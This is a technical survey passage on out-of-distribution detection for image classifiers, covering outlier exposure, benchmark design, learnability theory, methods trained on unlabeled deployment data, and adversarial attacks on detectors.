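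Hendrycks and colleagues found a larger effect with PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is rather than classifying it. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and scored each image by the number of bits per pixel needed to encode it, so improbable images get high scores. Before outlier exposure, the network assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC on house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. They then fine-tuned it with a loss that reaches zero once an outlier needs at least one more bit per pixel than a familiar image. The AUROC on house numbers rose to 75.8%, and the average over eight test sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%.

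Transfer can also fail on images that look nothing like the familiar data. After outlier exposure, the Tiny ImageNet classifier needed to reject 0.4% of familiar images to catch 95% of scene photographs. To catch 95% of noise images in which every pixel value is either $-1$ or $1$, it still had to reject 49.0% of familiar images, compared with 51.7% before outlier exposure. The training outliers were all photographs, so the network had no training in rejecting noise.

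Part of the problem with noise was the score. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using the outlier loss itself as the score. It depends on the probabilities of all 200 classes, while the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is only the highest of them. For another kind of noise, with normally distributed pixel values, switching from the MSP to this loss raised the AUROC from 76.5% to 97.1% with the same network, so the network's outputs contained information about this noise that the MSP didn't capture.

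### A test with three datasets

A detector can look good because the test outliers resemble those in training. To prevent this, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed OD-test, which uses three datasets:

1. The source dataset defines what is familiar.
2. A second dataset supplies outliers for fitting the detector, including its threshold.
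3. A third dataset supplies the outliers for the test.

They repeated this for every compatible combination of their datasets, which gave 308 experiments per method, and averaged the results. Every test had equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

One method was an ordinary binary classifier trained to separate the first dataset from the second. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from the third dataset. If it still accepted nearly all familiar images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers. In general, two-dataset tests overstated performance most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the training outliers.

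OD-test is stricter than AUROC because the threshold chosen on the second dataset must also work on the third. Suppose every familiar image has an MSP above 0.9 and every outlier in the second dataset scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 separates them perfectly. If the outliers in the third dataset all score 0.8, the AUROC is still 100%, but the detector accepts them all and its accuracy is 50%.

Shafaei and colleagues did not test outlier exposure, and their result for the binary classifier probably understates what that method can do. They took training outliers from one dataset at a time, whereas outlier exposure usually uses a large and varied collection. A network trained with outlier exposure also has to keep classifying the familiar images, which may discourage it from relying only on features that separate the two datasets. Still, the drop to 68% shows why near-perfect results on outliers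 like those in training are weak evidence of how well a detector will handle other kinds.

### OpenOOD and the shared source

OpenOOD v1.5 applies the same principle to outlier exposure by keeping the categories of training and test outliers apart. Zhang and colleagues built new outlier sets to do this. For CIFAR, they started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes absent from Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597 classes in a set called TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, they used the other 800 as outliers. They also held out separate outliers for tuning, so that nobody tunes a method on the test data.

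These are the average AUROC figures from three training runs with a ResNet-18:

| Familiar data | Near-OOD, MSP alone | Near-OOD, standard OE | Far-OOD, MSP alone | Far-OOD, standard OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Outlier exposure improved detection in five of the six comparisons and lowered classification accuracy by about half a point. Surprisingly, the gains were larger on near-OOD data, which are supposed to be harder to detect, than on far-OOD data. On far-OOD data, the method did worse than G-ODIN for CIFAR-100 and worse than ASH for ImageNet-200. G-ODIN, which trains without outliers, reached 85.7%. ASH reached 93.9% by removing most of an ordinary classifier's feature values before computing the score.

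Zhang and colleagues conclude from this pattern that training outliers help mainly when the unfamiliar test inputs resemble them. Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR, and TIN-597 both take their photographs from ImageNet, though from different categories.

The CIFAR-100 figures support this. The near-OOD score of 88.3% is the average of the AUROCs on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Neither can exceed 100%, so the AUROC on CIFAR-10 must have been at least 76.6%. In the 2018 experiments, which used different outliers, outlier exposure only raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 75.4% to 75.7%. If the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was close to 76.6% here, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have been almost 100%, and nearly all of the gain came from Tiny ImageNet, which shares a source with the training outliers.

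The network may have learned about kinds of object that appear in both TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, such as tools or furniture, or it may have learned how an ImageNet picture looks when shrunk to CIFAR's size. Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the network could use this second cue to separate familiar images from training outliers without knowing anything about their content. The cue would also work on Tiny ImageNet and fail on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the figures. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older test sets from the benchmark, resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN, because obvious artifacts made them too easy to detect.

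The ImageNet-200 results fit the second explanation. The familiar images and the training outliers both come from ImageNet, so a difference in source can't help, and the near-OOD gain was only 1.5 points. But the 2018 Tiny ImageNet result doesn't fit, because outlier exposure helped greatly even though all the images came from ImageNet. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200 are harder by design, which may account for the difference.

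Training on outliers also does not guarantee improvement. The benchmark also includes MixOE, MCD and UDG, which all use outliers in training. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, MCD reached 77.1% and UDG 78.0%, both worse than plain MSP, while MixOE reached 81.0%.

### Larger benchmarks

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared methods on small benchmarks and then on ImageNet. In one group of small tests, they trained on CIFAR-10 and used six other datasets as the unfamiliar data, including the resized LSUN set that Zhang and colleagues had left out because of its artifacts. In another, they split the classes of a dataset, so that the familiar and unfamiliar images differed mainly in class. Outlier exposure gave nearly perfect results in the first group. It often helped in the second group too, but less.

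The large benchmark tests semantic shift and covariate shift separately. For semantic shift, the familiar classes are those of ImageNet-1K, and the unfamiliar ones are carefully chosen from the larger ImageNet-21K. For covariate shift, the test images show familiar classes with corruptions such as blur, or in other styles such as drawings. Outlier exposure no longer performed best at this scale, but scores that depend on the length of the feature vector, such as the largest logit and the energy score, still worked fairly well.

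Wang and colleagues measured distances in feature space and found that the auxiliary outliers on the small benchmarks overlapped with the test outliers. They attribute much of the method's success there to this overlap. For ImageNet, they found it difficult to assemble outliers that cover the range of possible shifts. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K because it was hard to find training outliers that did not overlap with the test sets.

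Overlap can't fully explain the weak results at scale, because RecOE, the subspace method of Shen and colleagues, did much better than standard OE on ImageNet-1K. The weak results therefore also come partly from how standard OE uses its outliers, as well as from which outliers it trains on.

### A specialized domain

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tests the method on a narrow practical task rather than a general benchmark. A ResNet-18 sorts photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. It was trained on 8,527 labeled leaf photographs, with only 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The unfamiliar test images showed cars, textures and flowers.

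| Training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100.0% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| Standard OE | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy margins | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 21.2% |
| Reject class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

(The study's text gives an AUROC of 58% for ordinary training on flowers. Its main table gives 41.5%.)

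These results are good evidence that detection carries over to unseen kinds of novelty. A small set of general outliers greatly improved detection of all three kinds, while average accuracy per class barely changed, from 93.4% to 93.6%. For most methods, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers, even though cars look much less like leaves to a person.

But standard OE was far from the best way to use the outliers. On flowers, its FPR95 was worse than that of a network with separate yes-or-no outputs, which used no outliers. The reject class was almost perfect with the same 1,600 pictures. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* treats the reject class as an upper bound rather than a competitor because its outliers are labeled, but standard OE and energy training also rely on knowing which pictures are outliers. The reject-class network was also trained differently, which may partly explain the difference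 in results. It started from general ImageNet weights and learned its task and the outliers together, whereas the other two methods fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier.

The task also suits the method, because apple leaves look so alike that a network may need only to learn what a leaf looks like. Rejecting leaves with an unknown disease would be harder, and the study did not test this. Training from scratch with outliers did not converge reliably on a dataset this small, and combining too much weight on the outlier loss with too high a learning rate made the predictions for leaves uniform too. All the results come from one researcher who had limited computing power and tried few settings.

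### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem does not come only from the choice of outliers. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If an airplane has a feature that the network uses to recognize dogs, the network may confidently label it a dog. Low confidence indicates uncertainty about which label is right, not that the input lies outside all the classes.

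They illustrate this with a ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of 53.7% on dogs, barely better than guessing.

In another experiment, they took networks trained on ImageNet and looked for the directions in feature space that best separated familiar images from one kind of novelty. Restricting a distance-based detector to these directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions depended on the test set. With one network, the 32 directions that helped the detector recognize new object classes made it worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in the iNaturalist dataset.

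Outlier exposure partly addresses this objection because it trains the network to learn features that ordinary classification does not need. A cat-and-dog classifier trained with airplanes as outliers has to learn to tell airplanes from animals. But the only extra distinctions it learns are those that help it recognize its training outliers, and the experiment with feature directions suggests that these may not help it detect other kinds of novelty.

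Li and colleagues also object that training a network to be unsure about outliers still treats uncertainty about the label as a sign of unfamiliarity. The analysis by Bitterwolf and colleagues implies that this objection applies to the MSP but much less to the reject probability.

### Familiar objects that look different

A detector can also give low confidence to inputs it should recognize. A network that has learned to react to a change in where images come from may reject a blurry photo of a dog along with the real outliers.

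Li and colleagues report damage of this kind. Outlier exposure brought no gain on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and classification accuracy fell by more than 10% under covariate shift. This is a much larger drop than the half point or so in OpenOOD, where Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on images much like those in training. Low confidence by itself doesn't change the predicted class, but a network that has learned to even out its probabilities on unusual images has only small differences left between the classes, so blur or noise may more easily change which one comes first.

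Ordinary classifiers also have trouble with covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the familiar test images for ImageNet-1K. The AUROC of the plain MSP on near-OOD data fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. Accuracy on this expanded familiar set fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, so some of the rejections would have been useful, because the classifier would have mislabeled those images anyway. But a system that rejects all such images also rejects the ones it could have classified correctly, and a test that counts only unknown classes doesn't measure this loss.

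### What theory says about unseen novelty

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect novelty in general from labeled familiar examples, without any outliers. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest error its family of models could achieve as the number of examples grows. The same rate must hold for every combination of familiar data and novelty under consideration.

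If familiar and unfamiliar data can occur in any combination, detection is not learnable, except for trivial families of models. The main obstacle is overlap between the two kinds of data. Suppose a grainy photograph could show either a house cat, which is a known class, or a lynx, which is not. If one in ten such photographs shows a lynx at test time, the detector should accept them all and be wrong 10% of the time. If nine in ten do, it should reject them all. The familiar training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from them produces the same detector, which is wrong 90% of the time in one of the cases.

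Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. This happens when the set of possible inputs is infinite and the family of models can divide them only so finely, as is true of neural networks of a fixed size. For some arrangements of familiar data and novelty, every model in the family then has to accept some outliers or reject some familiar inputs. Which mistakes do the least harm depends on the novelty, which was not in the training data.

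They also identify assumptions that make detection learnable. One combination is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, only finitely many inputs are possible, and the family of models can divide those inputs in any way. Digital images satisfy the second condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible color images of CIFAR's size. Without further assumptions about which images are familiar, guaranteeing detection for every possible division of them could require a comparable number of examples.

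Another result shows that, if only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, for each familiar distribution, a single model must come close to the lowest possible error both on the familiar data and on every kind of novelty that could accompany it. The condition fails if, for example, rejecting lynxes requires a model that also rejects many house cats.

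Auxiliary outliers help only if they have something in common with the novelty the detector will encounter, and the training data cannot confirm that they do. Two deployments with the same familiar data and the same training outliers get the same detector, even if they encounter different kinds of novelty.

A natural reply is that these theorems cover every possible kind of novelty, while real systems receive far less varied inputs. Photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects, and make up a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements. A network trained to reject a wide range of photographs may need to extrapolate only a little to reject others. The results on emojis, letters and apple leaves support this reply, because in each case the training outliers had little in common with the test novelty except that both were real images.

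The reply is much less convincing for near-OOD data, where the overlap described in the theorem is common. Some photographs of a lynx are hard to tell from photographs of a cat, and a scene from a new category can look just like one from a known category. Outlier exposure gave almost no improvement for Places365 against other scene categories, or for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were natural in both cases, but they were so similar to the familiar ones that general outliers did little to help separate them.

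It is also hard to test how narrow natural novelty is. Researchers choose test sets from existing collections, many of which draw on the same few sources as the training outliers. A good average score on these sets is evidence about novelty that resembles them. The closest available check for anyone deploying a detector is probably to hold out whole sources as well as whole categories, fix the threshold in advance, and include familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

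## Learning a detector from unlabeled deployment data

A deployed classifier receives examples of the unfamiliar inputs it has to detect. A camera that tells deer from foxes will also photograph badgers, hikers and empty fields, so nobody has to guess in advance what else will turn up. But the pictures are unlabeled, and most show deer or foxes.

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, proposed training on this mixture, which they call wild data. They describe it as

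$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of familiar inputs, $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and $\pi$ is the unfamiliar share. Most of their experiments use $\pi = 0.1$, so nine in ten wild inputs are familiar. Familiar images can also slip into a collected outlier set by accident, but here they are the majority by design.

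All FPR95 figures below are shares of unfamiliar images accepted.

### Flagging as much as the limits allow

The method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, WOODS, trains a network to flag as many wild inputs as possible, subject to two limits:

$$\min_\theta\; P_{\text{wild}}(\text{accept}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{in}}(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \text{classification loss} \le \tau$$

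Both limits apply to the labeled familiar data. Without the first one, the best solution would be to reject everything. To see how it prevents this, let $F$ be the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags and $D$ the share of outliers that it flags. The flagged share of the wild data is

$$(1-\pi)F + \pi D$$

With $\pi = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the familiar inputs that the detector flags can make up at most 4.5% of the wild data. Once it reaches that maximum, it can flag more only by catching more outliers. If it also catches 80% of the outliers, it flags 12.5% of the wild data in total. The second limit stops the network from losing accuracy on its normal task to improve detection. WOODS can be trained without knowing $\pi$, but the argument holds only if the familiar inputs in the wild data resemble the labeled ones.

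The detector rejects an input when its energy is above zero. Counting rejections gives no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces each count with a smooth S-shaped function of the energy. It enforces the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which penalizes the network for exceeding a limit and increases the penalty between passes over the data if the network is still over that limit. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.05 and $\tau$ was twice the original network's classification loss.

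Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove, for two classes, that the detector's error on outliers exceeds the best achievable error by at most a term proportional to $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of outliers in the wild data. When that share is a tenth, an error of one percentage point in the share of wild data flagged can mean an error of ten points in the share of outliers detected. The bound also grows with the network's flexibility. They acknowledge that the usual measure of flexibility makes such bounds uninformative for deep networks, but argue that their training procedure limits the network's flexibility in practice.

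The main test used half of the CIFAR-100 training images as labeled data and mixed the other half with outliers from one of five datasets. The outliers used for testing were new images from the same dataset. With $\pi = 0.1$, the average FPR95 was 11.5% for WOODS, 18.9% for standard OE trained on the same mixture, and 72.1% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. A variant of WOODS that uses a small separate network for detection reached 7.8%.

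### Filtering outliers by their gradients

WOODS never decides which wild inputs are outliers. SAL (Separate And Learn), by Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first picks out the likely outliers and then trains a detector on them. (Du also led the work on VOS.) It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled familiar data, and compute the average gradient of its loss. This is the reference gradient.
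2. Run each wild input through the classifier, treat the predicted class as if it were the correct label, and compute the gradient of the loss. Subtract the reference gradient.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the resulting vectors extend farthest from zero overall. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
4. Score each input by the squared length of its vector along $v$, and keep those above a threshold $T$ as candidate outliers. A typical threshold lies above the scores of 95% of the labeled familiar data.
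5. Train a binary classifier to separate the labeled familiar data from the candidates, while continuing to train on the original task.

A gradient describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit an example better. Familiar inputs usually need changes close to the reference, whereas outliers tend to need larger ones. Suppose a familiar input has the vector $(0.1, -0.1)$, an outlier has $(2, 1)$, and $v$ is the unit vector in the outlier's direction. Squaring each vector's projection onto $v$ gives a score of 0.002 for the familiar input and 5 for the outlier.

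When Du and colleagues replaced the predicted labels with random ones, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 57.4%.

Their theory limits how many mistakes the filter makes. For the share of familiar wild inputs that it flags, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big[\,8\beta R^* + C\sqrt{d/n} + C\sqrt{d/((1-\pi)m)}\,\Big]$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest classification loss the network could achieve on familiar data, $\beta$ measures how fast the gradients can change as the weights change, $d$ is the number of weights, $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of labeled and wild examples, and $C$ is a constant. The bound on missed outliers also depends on how much the wild data's average gradient differs from the familiar data's. If the difference is large enough relative to $\pi$, the main term of that bound is zero.

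The final detector's error bound combines these quantities. Its term for familiar inputs mislabeled as outliers includes the factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$, which grows from 1 at $\pi = 0.5$ to 19 at $\pi = 0.05$. The bounds are tight only when there are many more examples than weights. This is rarely true of modern networks, so the experiments are better evidence that SAL works.

The candidates can contain many familiar inputs even if the filter is fairly accurate. For example, suppose 10,000 wild inputs contain 9,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 outliers ($\pi = 0.1$). A filter that flags 5% of the familiar inputs and 80% of the outliers returns 450 familiar inputs and 800 outliers, so 36% of the 1,250 candidates are mislabeled.

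Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and pictures of textures as the outliers. The fourth column below is calculated from the first three.

| $\pi$ | Familiar inputs flagged | Outliers missed | Candidates that are mislabeled | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 37% | 48% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 30% | 32% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 22% | 19% | 5.7% |
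| 0.5 | 4.7% | 20% | 6% | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 26% | 0.7% | 5.9% |

The final detector is almost equally good in every row, even when nearly half of its candidates are mislabeled. This may be partly because the metric, FPR95, allows a detector to reject 5% of familiar images. The mislabeled images are the few percent of familiar images with the most unusual gradients, so the detector probably learns to reject images like these, which has little effect on its score.

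The share of outliers matters more for other methods. These are FPR95 figures for CIFAR-100 with Places365 scenes as both the wild outliers and the test novelty:

| $\pi$ | Standard OE | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 6.2% |
| 0.1 | 60.2% | 29.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 55.7% | 29.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 40.2% | 21.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 19.8% | 11.3% | 2.8% |

(At $\pi = 0.1$, the WOODS figure belongs to the variant with a separate detection network. The main version had an FPR95 of 37.9%.)

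SAL does much worse when the outliers come from the same source as the familiar images. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes as familiar data and the other half as outliers, its FPR95 was 29.7%, compared with 41.3% for WOODS. Some of its near-perfect scores on outliers from other datasets probably come from detecting how those datasets' images look.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

WOODS and SAL both assume that the familiar part of the wild data looks like the labeled training set. In deployment, it often doesn't. A classifier trained on cars in sunshine will also receive cars in snow, which it should still recognize, along with deer, which it should reject. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore divide the wild data into three parts:

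$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

Snowy cars belong to the covariate part and deer to the semantic part.

The WOODS training objective rewards flagging both. Its limit on false alarms covers only the labeled data, so flagging a snowy car counts as a success. Training then raises the energy of snowy cars by lowering their logits, which makes the network worse at classifying them.

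Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, adds a margin to the first limit of WOODS. Nearly all labeled familiar inputs must have an energy below a negative number $\eta$, instead of only below zero. If the network's outputs change gradually between similar inputs, this also lowers the energy of an image of a snowy car and keeps its logit for "car" high.

For two classes, Bai and colleagues prove that every covariate-shifted input gets the correct label if

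$$\eta < -\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the greatest distance in feature space between a shifted input and the nearest familiar input of its class, and $L$ is the most that the difference between the two logits can change per unit of distance. If $L\delta = 4$, a margin of $-2.7$ is enough. The proof requires every labeled example to be classified correctly and to satisfy the margin. It also fixes the two logits as opposites, in which case the energy can never exceed $-\ln 2$, and a detector with its threshold at zero would accept every input, including outliers. The result therefore supports the gain in classification accuracy but not the claim that the method detects new classes.

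The main experiment used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise as the shifted images. Pictures of house numbers made up 10% of the wild data.

| Noisy images in the wild data | Accuracy on noisy images, WOODS | Accuracy on noisy images, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.3% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
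| 20% | 65.6% | 80.7% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 52.8% | 84.7% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 52.8% | 86.2% | 1.8% | 13.7% |

An ordinary classifier that had never seen the wild data was 75.1% accurate on the noisy images. When these images made up half of the wild data, WOODS was far less accurate on them, and standard OE was worse still, at 37.6%.

SCONE does better than the ordinary classifier without using any labels for the noisy images, but it misses about five times as many outliers as WOODS. The trade-off is similar on 100 ImageNet classes, where SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3% and FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to misread a snowy car compared with accepting a deer. A larger margin does not always help. Moving $\eta$ from $-10$ to $-20$ in the CIFAR-10 experiment left accuracy unchanged but raised FPR95 from 10.9%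 to 19.0%.

### Known classes hidden in another dataset

*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) studies a related problem in which the unlabeled pool comes from a different dataset but contains some of the familiar classes. In its benchmarks, the labeled data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and the pool is Tiny ImageNet. Test images count as familiar or unfamiliar based on their content rather than their dataset, so a Tiny ImageNet picture of a dog is familiar for CIFAR-10. A detector that only recognizes the look of Tiny ImageNet will wrongly reject that picture.

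Unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), the method introduced with these benchmarks, clusters the labeled and unlabeled images by their features at each pass. If labeled images of one class make up more than a set share of a cluster, UDG gives that class's label to every unlabeled image in the cluster. With a threshold of 80%, a cluster of 85 labeled dogs and 15 unlabeled images would add 15 images labeled as dogs to the training set. UDG treats the remaining unlabeled images as outliers and trains the network toward the uniform target on them. An auxiliary task trains the network to predict each image's cluster, which helps it learn about the content of the pool.

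*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* criticizes UDG for having to classify every unlabeled image as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Early in training, the features are poor and many of these assignments are wrong. The network then trains on the wrong assignments, which makes the next round of clustering worse.

Predictive sample assignment (PSA) adds a third option, leaving an image out. It trains on labeled data for 30 passes before setting two thresholds from the energies of the labeled images. For CIFAR-10, an unlabeled image counts as familiar if its energy is lower than that of 90% of the labeled images, and as an outlier if its energy is higher than that of 70% of them. PSA ignores the images in between for that pass. An additional loss pulls images of the same class together in feature space and treats all outliers as one more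 class. Finally, PSA trains again using the last selection.

These are average FPR95 figures over six test sets, with the MSP as the score:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard OE | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| ET-OOD, a later clustering method | 22.8% | 76.9% |
| PSA | 13.1% | 60.4% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 46.0%, so standard OE was worse than no outlier training. The third option accounts for a good part of PSA's advantage, since FPR95 rose to 20.5% without it. The threshold pair chosen for CIFAR-10 had the lowest FPR95 in the paper's comparison of settings, so the 13.1% may be slightly optimistic. The score also made a large difference on CIFAR-100, where replacing the MSP with an energy-based score from ET-OOD lowered PSA's FPR95 from 60.4% to 32.7%.

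Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *C-WOE*, keep all the unlabeled deployment data but use clustering to give likely outliers more weight than likely familiar inputs. They update the weights during training, which avoids an irreversible decision about each input. They report better results than earlier methods on both real and simulated data.

When outliers are rare, however, the weights have to differ greatly. If $\pi = 0.1$ and each outlier gets nine times the weight of a familiar input, familiar inputs still make up half the total weight.

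### If future novelty differs from the collected mixture

Wild data are useful because they contain the unfamiliar inputs that the system actually encounters. This advantage lasts only while new kinds of input resemble those in the collected sample. For example, a camera that photographed badgers in summer may photograph snowmobiles in winter, and a sample collected in summer would not include them.

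Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested such a change by replacing the outliers in the wild data with web pictures from 300K Random Images. The table shows FPR95 for CIFAR-100 with $\pi = 0.1$.

| Test novelty | Energy score, no wild data | WOODS, same novelty in the wild data | WOODS, web images in the wild data |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 79.5% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
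| LSUN scenes, cropped | 35.3% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |

WOODS still improves on the energy score alone in every row, but most of its advantage disappears, including nearly all of it for house numbers. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated because the networks in the last column trained for half as long.

More outliers in the mixture help, but not enough to close this gap. As $\pi$ rose from 0.05 to 1, the average FPR95 over these five tests fell from 59.1% to 46.6% for WOODS and from 75.4% to 45.0% for standard OE. The two methods are therefore about equal when the mixture contains only outliers, and WOODS's advantage at lower $\pi$ comes from being less affected by familiar images. Some of the harm at low $\pi$ comes from having fewer outliers in each batch, about 13 in a wild batch of 128 at $\pi = 0.1$.

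Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect the variant with a separate detection network to do worse than the energy-score variant when the kind of novel input changes, even though it did better when the kind stayed the same. Before any training on wild data, the energy score can already detect some outliers, but a new detection network can't.

SAL can also do worse when the test outliers differ from the wild outliers it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 rose from 0.7% to 7.5% when the wild outliers were web images instead of images from the test's own dataset. A smaller difference can matter too. Du and colleagues trained SAL with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the wild outliers, then tested it on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures. It accepted 43.1% of them as familiar. With the two versions swapped, it accepted 19.3%. Both versions come from the same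 collection of photographs, so SAL must have learned partly from how the images were prepared.

Near-OOD detection remains difficult even when the wild outliers come from the same dataset as the test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the source of both sets of outliers, SAL accepted 24.5% of the unfamiliar images and WOODS accepted 38.9%. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, DAL, which trains on worst-case outliers, accepted 25.5%, although its training outliers were general web pictures. The two studies used different amounts of labeled data, but wild data seem to have helped little here.

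The CIFAR experiments simulate deployment data by mixing existing datasets in fixed proportions, so evidence from real deployments would be more convincing. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* calls the assumption behind WOODS the most realistic of those it compares, but its own wild data are also a mixture, made from held-out plant photographs and pictures from ImageNet-O. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also chose settings for WOODS using a validation set that included known outliers, which an operator with only unlabeled data would not have. To find out whether the detector still works, someone would have to label at least a small sample of the deployment data and repeat this as the inputs change.

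## Adversarial attacks on trained detectors and robust training

In the tests so far, nobody had altered the unfamiliar images to fool the detector. Some systems will receive inputs from people who want them to fail, and a detector with excellent scores on ordinary test sets can be easy to fool deliberately.

### Two kinds of attack

The usual threat model lets the attacker change every pixel value slightly. With values between 0 and 1, the attacker may replace an image $x$ with any valid image in the set

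$$B(x, \epsilon) = \{u : |u_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every pixel value } j\}$$

Researchers call this set a ball of radius $\epsilon$. A common radius is 8/255, or eight steps of brightness out of 255, and a person still sees the same thing in the altered picture. Most tests also assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and can use its gradients to search the ball for the most misleading image.

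Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of attack in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. An outlier attack makes an unfamiliar input look familiar, so that the system classifies a mailbox as a stop sign. An inlier attack makes a familiar input look unfamiliar, so that the system ignores a real stop sign.

Many defenses cover only outlier attacks, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a robust detector should withstand both outlier and inlier attacks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, exclude inlier attacks. They argue that some small changes make a familiar image so atypical that a detector could reasonably reject it, and that protecting familiar images lowers accuracy. Excluding them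 is sensible if a person reviews whatever the detector rejects, but less so if a car fails to stop because its detector rejected a stop sign.

Chen and colleagues attacked both groups with a radius of only 1/255. The AUROC of standard OE, averaged over six test sets, fell from 98.5% to 25.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.7% to 2.9% on CIFAR-100. Random scoring gives 50%. On a set of traffic signs, standard OE still reached 96.1% under attack, so the damage depends a lot on the task.

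### Why low confidence at the outliers is not enough

The loss in standard OE depends on the network's output at each sampled outlier. It does not control how fast that output changes nearby.

Suppose a ten-class network gives all classes equal probability on a CIFAR-sized outlier, so the outlier loss is already at its minimum. The image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose also that changing any of these values in the right direction raises one particular logit relative to all the others, by 0.5 per unit of change. If every value moves by only 1/255 in the right direction, the small effects add up to a lead of $3072 \times 0.5/255$, or about 6, for that logit, and the network's confidence rises from 10% to 98%.

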